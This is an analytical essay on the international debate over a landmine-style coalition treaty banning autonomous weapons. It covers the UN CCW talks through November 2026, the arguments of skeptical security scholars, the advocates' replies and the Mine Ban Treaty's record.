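# Security scholars' doubts about a landmine-style treaty for autonomous weapons

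## The landmine treaty and why it is proposed as a model

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. For example, an operator might send a drone over an area, where its software picks out and strikes a vehicle or person. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and a majority now want a treaty to restrict them, but the United States and Russia do not. Many supporters of a treaty therefore look to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which willing states negotiated and signed without waiting for the three major powers, the United States, Russia and China. Several security scholars think this precedent is misleading. They include Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist and former Pentagon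 official. They doubt that a treaty without the major powers would restrain weapons that those powers expect to need.

The definition is narrower than much of the news coverage implies. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, distinguishes systems that help a human operator find targets from weapons that attack without further human approval. Armies have used AI-assisted targeting in Ukraine and the Middle East. It is less certain how far they have gone beyond it. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, cites activists who say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflict zones, though not yet widely.

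### From the 1995 deadlock to the Ottawa treaty

An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive device that lies in or on the ground and goes off when a person steps on it or comes near. Nobody decides at that moment whether the person is a lawful target, which is one reason people compare mines with autonomous weapons. A mine explodes whether the person is a soldier or a farmer, and it can stay live for decades after the war ends. In the early 1990s, mines killed or maimed thousands of people a year, mostly civilians. Six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992.

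The obvious place to seek a ban was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN agreement. States negotiate separate protocols under the CCW, each with rules for one category of weapon. There are now five, including one on blinding lasers and one on explosive remnants of war (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). (Magnus Løvold reports on the Geneva talks for Lex International, which advocates a treaty on autonomous weapons.) The CCW's parties, now 128, decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision.

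When the CCW's first review conference opened in 1995, 14 states favoured a total ban on antipersonnel mines. The talks ended in May 1996 with an amended protocol that let armies keep using mines under certain conditions. For instance, metal detectors had to be able to find the mines, and those laid outside marked and guarded areas had to destroy or deactivate themselves after a time. States could put off some of these obligations for nine years. By the end of the talks, about 40 governments supported a total ban, but the CCW required consensus, so even a large majority could not have adopted one there.

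In October 1996, Canada hosted 75 states in Ottawa to discuss strategy for a ban on landmines. Full participants had to endorse the aim of a ban beforehand, and the other states came as observers. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, closed the meeting by challenging the states to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 and sign a finished treaty. Few of the diplomats present were prepared for this. Austria supplied a draft, and states negotiated the final text in Oslo in September 1997. The United States took part and asked for exceptions, including one for its mines in Korea. The other delegations refused, and the United States did not sign. In December 1997, 14 months after Axworthy's challenge, 122 states signed the treaty.

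Their treaty, which several European states have since left, prohibits its members from using, producing, stockpiling or transferring antipersonnel mines. The method by which they reached it, usually known as the Ottawa model, has four features:

- **Willing states only.** Governments joined because they already accepted the goal, so they bargained over terms and timing and not over whether to have a ban.
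- **No veto.** The rules at Oslo allowed a two-thirds majority to settle disputed points. That is why the conference could turn the American requests down.
- **Campaigners at the centre.** The landmine campaign helped to shape the text, sat in the room at Oslo and pressed governments at home to attend and sign.
- **A total ban.** The treaty permits no reservations and makes no exception for "smarter" mines. This spared the negotiators an argument over which mines were acceptable, and it gave the public a demand that anyone could understand.

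The features depend on one another. A group that admits only willing states can work without a veto, which lets it insist on a total ban. But states that reject the goal stay out, so the result is a coalition treaty among willing states, without the major military powers.

### The same forum, three decades later

Talks on autonomous weapons have run in the CCW for more than a decade, under the same consensus rule. In 2023 the parties told a group of governmental experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the Netherlands chaired the group and presented it with successive drafts. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later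 more than 70 countries took that view. The experts agreed on a set of elements in September 2026, though Løvold reports that American and Russian delegates had deleted or weakened widely supported provisions.

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama tried to turn the elements into a treaty. They proposed 25 days of negotiations during 2027, with a draft protocol due that year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the coming review conference, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft due by the end of 2028. Both plans kept the negotiations inside the CCW, where the United States and Russia could block them. The seven states were more cautious in this than Canada, which had started the landmine treaty process outside the CCW in 1996.

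The extent of their support became visible on 29 October in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and where no state has a veto. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, five voted against it and nine abstained. The five were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The 163 votes may overstate support for a binding treaty, because the resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", and a government could vote for that while wanting an instrument with no legal force. The resolution also could not oblige the CCW to do anything.

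### What the major powers want

The US government explained its opposition in a working paper of 4 November, which Edwards summarises. It proposed five more years of expert work, leading to a nonbinding instrument. The government argued that a new treaty is unnecessary because international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies to autonomous weapons. It added that states can adopt nonbinding rules faster and update them as the technology changes. It also said that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy, appropriately used, can lower the risk to civilians. Finally, it objected that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it. The Mine Ban Treaty did create such a regime, and its supporters thought the treaty was worthwhile despite this drawback.

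Russia also rejects binding rules. Løvold reports that the Russian and American governments have both said they prefer open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. But Russian diplomats did more than the Americans to obstruct the process. They held up the agenda on the first day of the review conference. On the last day, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), they repeatedly took the floor to raise objections and propose minor amendments.

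China's position is less clear. It was not among the five states that voted no in October, and news reports on the November conference name the United States, Russia and sometimes Israel as the opponents, but this does not mean China supports the treaty that campaigners want. In a 2018 position paper for the CCW's expert group, it defined the weapons of concern so narrowly that few real systems would qualify, and a ban on those terms would restrict a military power very little. Among other criteria, a weapon had to be impossible to switch off and able to learn in ways that exceeded human expectations.

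### The review conference of November 2026

The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and was due to end on Friday the 20th, but ran into Saturday morning. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday, a "framework protocol" replaced the protocol, and nobody seemed to know what that was. Supporters of a treaty then made further concessions, first accepting an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption that it would become a protocol, and then giving up the presumption.

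At about 2 a.m., the draft called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The draft no longer included a commitment to binding law, but Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m., both had been removed. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with its legal status left open and two more years to work on it.

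Løvold's account deserves some caution because he is a committed supporter of the treaty and the decisive sessions took place behind closed doors. His main point is also supported by Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that Thöni told the news agency AFP that some countries, which he did not name, had objected to "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate".

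Opinions differ on how much the states achieved. Thöni expected the next two years to settle which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it merely allows states to regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that the glass could look half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the parties had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument (ICRC 2026). The talks continue, and a binding protocol remains possible in 2028, but it still requires the consent of the United States and Russia. The mine talks of 1996, unlike these talks so far, produced a protocol with legal force.

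### Fourteen states then, ninety-eight now

Far more states support a treaty on autonomous weapons than opposed landmines at the same stage. Fourteen states opposed landmines in 1995, while 98 had backed a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons by the middle of the 2026 conference. The count of 98 comes from *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, and Reuters also reported about 100 states. Campaigners often cite 130, but that exceeds the CCW's whole membership, so it must include countries that had no say in Geneva.

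The 14 governments in 1995, however, wanted to ban all antipersonnel mines, whereas many advocates of a binding instrument on autonomous weapons want to forbid some and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch, for example, would prohibit weapons that target people or that operate without meaningful human control, and would regulate others. A government can therefore count itself among the 98 if it wants to outlaw drones that hunt people but keep automatic defences against incoming missiles. Support today is much broader, but the demand is less definite, so the fourth feature of the Ottawa model may be missing.

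It is also unclear how many of the 98 would act without the major powers. Brazil said in 2025, on behalf of 42 countries, that they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW". Belgium warned in October 2026 that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the forum, but it did not threaten to leave.

Campaigners are less hesitant about taking the issue elsewhere. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, urged frustrated states to take it to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". Løvold drew the same conclusion. The new forum could be the General Assembly, which decides by majority and convened the conference that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, or a free-standing conference like the one in Oslo. By early December 2026 no government appears to have publicly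 offered to lead either. Only two weeks had passed since the talks ended, though, and Canada issued its challenge five months after the CCW had finished with mines.

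## The skeptics' case: military value and the absent major powers

The scholars who doubt that a coalition treaty would work disagree about what to do instead, and some want a different kind of treaty. Scharre led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomy in weapons and later wrote *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons. He thinks governments will not give up these weapons altogether but might accept narrower limits.

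Horowitz, who later oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the same policy, is more comfortable with the weapons themselves. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a March 2026 interview with Schneider, he said the ethical arguments against them were "not that persuasive" if a human remains accountable and the machine hits its target more reliably than an exhausted young soldier would.

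Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, rejected a ban as early as 2013. In The New Republic's *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S.*, they argued that a treaty would not constrain the states most inclined to abuse autonomous weapons and would give them an advantage over states that obeyed it. They also thought automation might spare civilians, because human soldiers make mistakes out of fear, anger and fatigue. Scharre objects to a total ban mainly because he expects that states will not agree to it or keep to it, whereas Anderson and Waxman would have opposed one even if every state had been ready to sign.

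### What has made weapons bans work

Most of these arguments draw on the history of earlier bans. Two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, have each gone through that history and listed what seems to decide whether a ban succeeds. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, summarise both lists and build their own framework on them. (Megan Lamberth is a former associate fellow at Scharre's think tank.)

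Watts uses six criteria to assess how likely a weapon is to be regulated: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety. States resist regulating a weapon that works well or that their forces already use widely. They also tend to tolerate weapons whose wounds field hospitals know how to treat. Notoriety, which campaigners can create, makes regulation easier. Novelty has sometimes helped regulation and sometimes hindered it. Powerful states have often tried to suppress weapons that threatened the existing order, but they usually failed. In the twelfth century the papacy banned the crossbow, which let a commoner with little training kill a knight, but within decades armies across Europe were using it.

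Crootof considers only outright bans and lists eight factors. Several overlap with Watts's, but she also asks whether a weapon is the only way to achieve some goal, whether the ban is narrow and clear, whether an earlier treaty already covers the weapon, and how many states join. She adds that it matters which states join, because she thinks it would be hard to call a ban a success if nearly every country ratified it but the countries that make or use the weapon did not.

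Autonomous weapons do badly on some of these criteria. They are militarily useful, and they do not cause a new kind of injury. The new injuries caused by poison gas and blinding lasers helped turn opinion against those weapons. A drone's explosive charge wounds a soldier in the same way whether a pilot or software chose the target, so the objection has to rest on who made the decision or on the danger to civilians.

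Scharre and Lamberth group such factors into the *desirability* and *feasibility* of arms control. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which covers cruel injuries, indiscriminate effects and threats to political stability. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can comply with it in practice, whether states can verify that others are complying, and how many states have to cooperate. Arms control has the best chance when both are high. Military value matters most, because states put their own security first.

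They count an agreement as successful only if it restrains what states do, but they see success as a matter of degree and think a partly successful agreement can still reduce harm. By this standard, a treaty with 150 signatures that changed nobody's conduct would be a failure, and the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded when they avoided an arms race in anti-satellite weapons without signing anything. This view is more favorable to a coalition treaty than Scharre's later statements are.

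In slides for a talk, *An Overview of Autonomy in Weapon Systems and International Negotiations*, Horowitz (2021) named three conditions under which international agreements work: demonstrated harm, clear scope, and little or no military utility for large and small militaries alike. The harm from landmines was plain by 1997, but in 2021 Horowitz thought that lethal autonomous weapons did "not really exist" yet, so nobody could point to comparable harm from them.

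### Why a treaty might need one's rivals

Put together, the skeptics' writings give an argument against a coalition treaty in four steps:

1. States keep weapons that they expect to need.
2. In war, states obey limits on weapons mainly because they fear that the enemy will reply in kind.
3. A treaty that a state's rivals have not joined offers it no such mutual restraint.
4. The treaty therefore restrains mainly the states that would not have built the weapon anyway.

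The best evidence for the role of reprisals comes from the political scientist James Morrow, who studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Lamberth and Scharre report in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that he found treaties helped states coordinate, but that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying after an enemy had stopped, but Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare."

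Governments have sometimes written this condition into their commitments. Before they ratified the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas warfare, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would no longer bind them if others broke it. Restraint in bombing cities during the Second World War depended on the same condition, but without a treaty that both sides trusted. Germany and Britain both wanted restraint and at first attacked only military targets. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler answered with the Blitz.

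A coalition treaty on autonomous weapons would start without a mutual interest in restraint between rivals. If Poland joined and Russia did not, Poland's compliance would give Russia no reason to hold back. Scharre (2024), in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, concludes that a ban is "meaningless if it does not include the world's major military powers". Horowitz observed in 2021 that supporters of a ban were generally smaller countries without major militaries. Support has since broadened, but the United States and Russia still do not back a ban.

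Some opponents of a ban also make a complaint that fits poorly with the fourth step. Hitoshi Nasu and Christopher Korpela of the US Military Academy argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the "Stop the Killer Robot" Debate* that a treaty would not bind states outside it and would deprive law-abiding states of technology that might decide a future war. Anderson and Waxman had the same worry. But the treaty would deprive its members of little if they would never have built autonomous weapons anyway. If it did take valuable weapons from them, it would be restraining some states. A critic can consistently call the treaty both useless and dangerous only if the two complaints are about different members.

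Morrow's evidence also does not fully support the conclusion, because it concerns how armies behave once a war has begun. The Mine Ban Treaty obliges its members to destroy their stocks in peacetime, so that a commander under pressure has no mines to lay. Scharre and Lamberth themselves suggest that states might have shown more restraint with gas, submarines and bombers if they had not owned them when war broke out. Destroying stocks helps less, though, if an army can turn the drones it already has into autonomous weapons by changing their software.

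### How valuable the weapons are

Chemical weapons are an important exception to the claim that states keep useful weapons. Even the threat of gas forces soldiers into masks and protective suits, which slow them down, narrow their vision and spoil their aim, yet states have mostly refrained from using it in battle. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, and the states that have them will not give them up. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the difference to the size of the military advantage. They argue that nuclear weapons give their owners an advantage that nothing else does, while for most states the suffering gas causes and the risk of reprisal outweigh its usefulness. They call it "oversimplified" to say that no weapon with military value can be banned.

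But the exception supports the skeptics on reciprocity. Nazi Germany killed huge numbers of people with gas but did not use it against powers that could retaliate in kind, and Bashar al-Assad used it on Syrians who could not. Having gas of their own helped protect the British and the Soviets. A state that scrapped its autonomous weapons under a coalition treaty would give up this kind of protection, though it could still retaliate by other means.

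Much therefore depends on whether autonomous weapons are merely useful or close to indispensable. Scharre has not been consistent about this. In his 2024 article, he writes that their military value is still unknown, which makes governments reluctant to renounce them, but a few pages later he says that attempts to ban them entirely are probably futile because their value is "simply too great". He and Lamberth had earlier warned that militaries' belief in AI as a "game-changing" technology, some of it hype, could itself hinder arms control. Arguing that the weapons are too valuable to ban could have the same effect.

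The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence of autonomous weapons' military value. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone over a radio link, which the enemy can jam or trace to find and kill the pilot. A drone that finishes the attack on its own avoids the jamming and reduces the danger to the pilot. According to Horowitz, some Ukrainian drones can now do this over roughly the last kilometre, and he calls the ability an "absolute necessity" for armies that face heavy jamming. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable several kilometres long also cannot be jammed, but the cable can break or be cut.

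Much of this evidence, though, concerns something short of an autonomous weapon. Scharre (2026), in *Losing the War of the Future*, describes Ukrainian drones that fly the last several hundred metres to a target on their own when jamming breaks the link. If the pilot has already picked the target, the software only completes an attack that a human chose, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could allow such drones. Horowitz counts about 40 militaries that have fielded autonomous systems since the early 1980s, such as the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship too fast for its crew to respond. These systems have proved useful, but many treaty advocates would let states keep such defences.

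There is less public evidence for drones that search for their own targets. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said its Scout drone had carried out small-scale autonomous attacks, but Scharre notes that nobody had independently verified this. Semafor reports that Ukraine may have killed Russian soldiers with AI-powered drones as early as 2024. Scharre thinks the step from existing drones to ones that hunt for targets is technically small, and he expects armies to take it. He told the podcast publisher 80,000 Hours that competition would press militaries to take humans out of the loop "at least in certain kinds of scenarios". That seems right, but it is a forecast, and most of the battlefield evidence so far comes from weapons that a treaty might allow rather than the ones it would ban.

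### From a few armies to many

The comparison with landmines also depends on who has the weapon. In *The United States should drop its opposition to a killer robot treaty*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lisa Bergstrom (2019) noted that armies had laid mines all over the world for decades, in large wars and small ones. A mine treaty without the major powers could therefore still cover many of the states that used mines. Bergstrom expected only the most advanced militaries to use autonomous weapons for some time, so a treaty without them would leave out nearly every state with the interest and ability to deploy such weapons. She also doubted that Russia would feel constrained by a stigma from a treaty it had no part in making.

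Seven years later, the hardware, at least, has spread much further than she expected. Ukraine produces four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000, according to Scharre's 2026 article. Iran has supplied Russia with thousands of drones, and Russia has built tens of thousands more from Iranian designs. Small military drones grew out of a hobby market that one Chinese company, DJI, dominates. The richest military has had trouble keeping up. The Pentagon's 2023 Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but delivered hundreds.

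Figures on drone use can overstate the role of autonomous weapons, because an attack drone can fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch, without selecting a target itself. Zakaria, in *Iran and the new arithmetic of war*, reports that drones made up about 71 percent of recorded strikes on Gulf states in the first week of Iran's retaliation in 2026, and quotes Horowitz on an "era of precise mass in war". Scharre says that most drones today are remotely piloted or use simple automation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) doubts that even the US military can transform itself soon by putting AI into physical autonomous systems. Still, a country that already builds drones by the million needs mainly software and cheap sensors to make them autonomous, and Scharre expects that more states and nonstate groups will soon have drones that can strike despite jamming.

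This makes autonomous weapons more like mines than they were in 2019, which weakens Bergstrom's objection. If dozens of countries could soon field them, a coalition treaty might include many potential users, and their restraint would protect people even if the United States and Russia stayed out.

But the spread of these weapons also makes the treaty harder to sustain. Scharre and Lamberth argue that a widely available weapon is more difficult to control because more states have to cooperate. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could settle many questions between themselves. With autonomous weapons, a government might have to worry about a neighbour, the neighbour's suppliers and an armed group that cannot sign a treaty. The states that have learned most about these drones are also fighting wars or preparing for them. In 2019, most members of a coalition treaty would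 have been giving up something they could not yet build, whereas a state joining today might be giving up a cheap way to hold off a larger army. Its membership would mean more, but its government would have more reason to refuse.

### What the skeptics would do instead

Scharre's 2024 article proposes five measures that governments could pursue separately and in different forums. The most ambitious is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A machine would struggle to tell whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer protecting his land, or whether a soldier is really surrendering. Scharre thinks the harm these weapons could do far exceeds their military value, which makes them the best candidates for a ban under the 2022 framework.

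That judgement looks less secure after two more years of war. Scharre himself wrote in 2026 that drones now cause most Russian casualties. Remote pilots still control most of these drones, but an army that relies on them against infantry has a strong reason to make them autonomous, so that they keep working when the enemy jams the signal. If Scharre is right that a general ban is meaningless without the major powers, an antipersonnel ban would need them just as much.

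He also wants governments to adopt a principle on the minimum human involvement in decisions to kill. A person would need enough information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether an attack was lawful, and states could agree to limit each weapon to a certain area, period and set of targets. He is willing to take the principle to the General Assembly, and it could be legally or politically binding. Such a limited rule is easier for the major powers to accept than a total ban, but their armies may find it harder to keep. In the cases he and Lamberth collected, states have generally kept total bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. In the First World War, for example, Germany at first tried to follow rules that required submarines to surface and warn merchant ships before sinking them, but surfacing exposed the submarines to attack, and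 the restraint did not last.

Two of his other proposals need fewer participants. One is an agreement among nuclear powers to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, as the United States and Britain have promised to do. The other would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near each other, modelled on a 1972 agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between the American and Soviet navies. In 2023 a Russian fighter interfered with an American drone over the Black Sea and made it crash. Humans decided how to respond, but an autonomous drone might have fired back if programmed to. These agreements could prevent an accidental war, though they would do little to protect civilians or soldiers targeted by drones. The fifth measure is to share good methods for testing military AI.

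Bergstrom wanted a more conventional solution, a modest CCW treaty that included the United States. Her precedent was the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. The US government had long resisted any restriction, but during the talks the Pentagon adopted a limited ban of its own, which became the basis for a compromise. She hoped the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons could serve the same purpose. The American position in November 2026 shows that Washington is far from such a compromise. A treaty that includes the major powers might restrain more, but it is currently no easier to get than one without them.

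Horowitz prefers confidence-building measures, practical steps such as common standards and the exchange of safety practices. Anderson and Waxman had likewise wanted the United States to set strict standards for legal review and develop them with like-minded partners. The main recent effort is a series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. About 60 countries endorsed the documents from each of the first two summits, in 2023 and 2024. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that only 35 endorsed the document from the February 2026 summit in Spain, and that neither the United States nor China did. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* says Russia and Israel also refused.

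The skeptics' alternative is also losing the major powers. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, advise medium-sized states to carry on with it without worrying much about how far Washington and Beijing take part. This advice does not necessarily contradict the case against a coalition treaty, because proper software testing makes an army's weapons safer whatever its rivals do, whereas giving up a useful weapon is risky if rivals keep theirs. But good testing does not stop anyone from building autonomous weapons. Scharre made a similar criticism of the political declaration that the United States launched in 2023, which more than 50 governments had joined by early 2024. He considered its principles sound but said it places no meaningful restrictions on autonomous weapons that target people.

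## The advocates' reply and the landmine treaty's record

The fullest reply to these doubts is Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), which answers 16 objections to a ban on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in its early years. It replied to critics who called a ban unrealistic that people had said the same about landmines and cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area, and that governments later banned both.

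This is a good answer to anyone who thinks states could never agree on a treaty. Human Rights Watch also pointed to how many states had joined the earlier bans and how well they had complied. But the skeptics mainly worry about the armies of states that stay out of a treaty, so the advocates also need the treaty to influence states that never sign.

### How a treaty might reach states outside it

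Advocates expect stigma to restrain states that stay outside a treaty. Human Rights Watch argued that an absolute ban would attach the most stigma to autonomous weapons and so influence even those states. A government that had not joined might hold back because allies that had joined refused to take part in operations with the weapon, or because its own voters had come to find the weapon repugnant.

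Advocates of a landmine-style treaty argue that its rule has to be simple. If a treaty allows a weapon in some circumstances, somebody has to work out after each attack whether it was permitted, and an army that owns the weapon for one purpose will be tempted to use it for others. Armies used cluster munitions in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006, though the weapons' defenders used to say that an army could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert. Human Rights Watch has since accepted regulation for some autonomous weapons, although its own 2016 objections would apply to that regulation.

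A treaty could also be useful to its members even if it did not affect anyone else. It would stop their defence ministries from commissioning the forbidden weapons, and their lawyers would no longer have to argue over whether such weapons were legal. Some people in industry might welcome this. In 2016 Roger Carr, the chairman of the British arms company BAE Systems, called it "fundamentally wrong" to delegate decisions to kill to machines and pledged that his company would never do so. A later chairman might drop that pledge, but a treaty could turn it into law if Britain joined.

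Any state can veto a ban within the CCW. The German political scientist Frank Sauer, in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016), hoped for a ban there but thought that like-minded states should continue elsewhere with the campaigners if the talks came to nothing. Willing states had already done this for cluster munitions, concluding their own treaty in 2008, three years before the CCW's talks on those weapons collapsed. Shortly before the review conference of November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that a failure to act there would leave civilians dangerously exposed, but the conference dropped even the word "negotiate".

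### Russell's appeal to self-interest

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also spent more than a decade working on verification for the nuclear test-ban treaty, argues in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that campaigners made a strategic mistake by concentrating on machines that hit civilians by accident. He is more worried about machines that work as intended. A flying robot smaller than a tin of shoe polish could carry three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range, and a shipping container might hold a million such robots. Since nobody has to steer each one, a small group could launch them all at once and choose the victims by age, sex or ethnicity. Russell regards them as cheap weapons of mass destruction and thinks the major powers should want to prevent them for their own safety.

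Russell's precedent is biological weapons. In 1966 American scientists warned President Johnson that such weapons would become cheap and widespread once somebody had perfected them. Richard Nixon came to agree that they would make the United States less secure and renounced them in 1969, and Britain helped start the negotiations that led to an international ban. But Nixon still had nuclear weapons, so he gave up less than a government would by renouncing autonomous drones during an arms race. When Russell presented his argument in Geneva in 2015, it made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and the British.

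Even if Russell is right, his point is more a reason for the major powers to join a treaty than an argument for a coalition treaty. In 2019 he and others, including opponents of a ban, considered a compromise that those powers might find easier to accept, which would set a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons. This would rule out swarms of tiny weapons but allow autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams.

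Russell thought this would be better than nothing, though governments would in effect have accepted that machines may decide whom to kill. He also expected manufacturers to keep pushing against the size limit.

### Banning a weapon before armies have it

In 1995 the CCW's members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had deployed them. Human Rights Watch cites that ban to answer the objection that banning autonomous weapons would be premature. It argues that governments are reluctant to give up a weapon once they have invested in it, especially if their competitors have it too. The skeptics make a very similar argument about rivals, and it is a good reason to act early.

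In 2016 Sauer wrote that only precursors and technology demonstrators existed, and he thought a ban would work best while nobody had the weapons. Ten years later, that early stage has passed. Armies are using drones that finish an attack without an operator, and some may already choose their own targets.

The laser ban also required little sacrifice from the armies that accepted it, because they could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs. Sauer, who wanted a ban, conceded that autonomy has more military relevance than blinding lasers and that the comparison therefore "carries only so far". The protocol was negotiated in the CCW with American consent, so it is a precedent for banning a weapon in advance but not for doing so without the major powers.

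### Supporters who would not copy the landmine campaign

Some of the sharpest critics of using the landmine treaty as a model want autonomous weapons to be regulated. In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. They concluded that the campaign was unlikely to succeed because it had copied the earlier campaigns' strategy without adapting it to a different problem. They wanted it to reconsider its forum, its arguments and the kind of rule it was asking for.

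Autonomy is a feature that many different weapons can have, some of them only part of the time, so a treaty cannot name it as it would an object like a mine. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) therefore argued for a legal obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. This obligation would govern how armies use their weapons and would not require a list of forbidden devices. It comes close to Scharre's principle of minimum human involvement, but would be legally binding. Sauer agreed with the skeptics that the military value of autonomy is hard to give up, but thought that the strategic and ethical risks outweighed it.

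Rosert and Sauer also thought that campaigners should put human dignity first. The landmine campaign could rely on the harm to civilians because a mine cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and a better fuse was unlikely to change that. Software may get better at making this distinction, which would weaken an argument based on mistakes but not the objection that a machine should not decide to kill a person. Russell also thinks that the campaign put too much emphasis on accidents, but he would emphasize national security instead.

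Their advice makes legal sense, but it might weaken the campaign. "Ban landmines" needed no explanation, whereas governments have debated the meaning of the diplomatic phrase "meaningful human control" for more than a decade, and it is harder to shame a state for having too little such control.

### What the mine ban has changed

The Mine Ban Treaty has clearly reduced its members' stockpiles. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that 94 of them have finished destroying their stocks, over 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine still have mines they were due to destroy by 2008 and 2010 respectively. The trade in mines also nearly stopped, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). More than 50 countries once produced antipersonnel mines. The Monitor's 2025 list has 12 producers, all outside the treaty, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or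 developing them. The landmine campaign publishes the Monitor, but these figures are not very contentious, and the Monitor also reports plenty that embarrasses the treaty's supporters.

The number of lives the treaty has saved is harder to estimate. Recorded casualties fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013 but have since risen. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) cites the newest Monitor's count of 6,929 people killed or wounded in 2025, 84 percent of them civilians. Half of these casualties occurred in Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the treaty.

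The totals also include people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs and by homemade mines, which armed groups lay in many countries whose governments belong to the treaty. In 2024 homemade mines caused 2,077 casualties and factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540, though casualties from factory-made mines had tripled since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the 2025 total to new use, production and acquisition of mines, but that explains only part of it. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half because civilians returning home after the Assad government fell crossed ground where mines and other explosives already lay. A change in the total may therefore reflect an old war or a shortage of clearance teams, so it is weak evidence of whether stigma works.

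Current mine use is better evidence on that point. The 2026 Monitor found new use by the governments of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. All except Ukraine are outside the treaty. About 35 states are outside it, so the great majority of non-members are apparently not laying mines. This gives advocates some support, but most of those states were not fighting a war in which they would have wanted mines.

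Russia has used landmines extensively in Ukraine since February 2022, and its minefields helped stop the Ukrainian counteroffensive of 2023. There is little sign that the disapproval of more than 160 governments restrained Russia.

### American policy since 2014

The United States is the best example of stigma affecting a non-member. From the end of the 1991 Gulf War until at least 2024, its only known use of antipersonnel mines was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. In 2024 it was among the three largest donors to mine clearance and related work.

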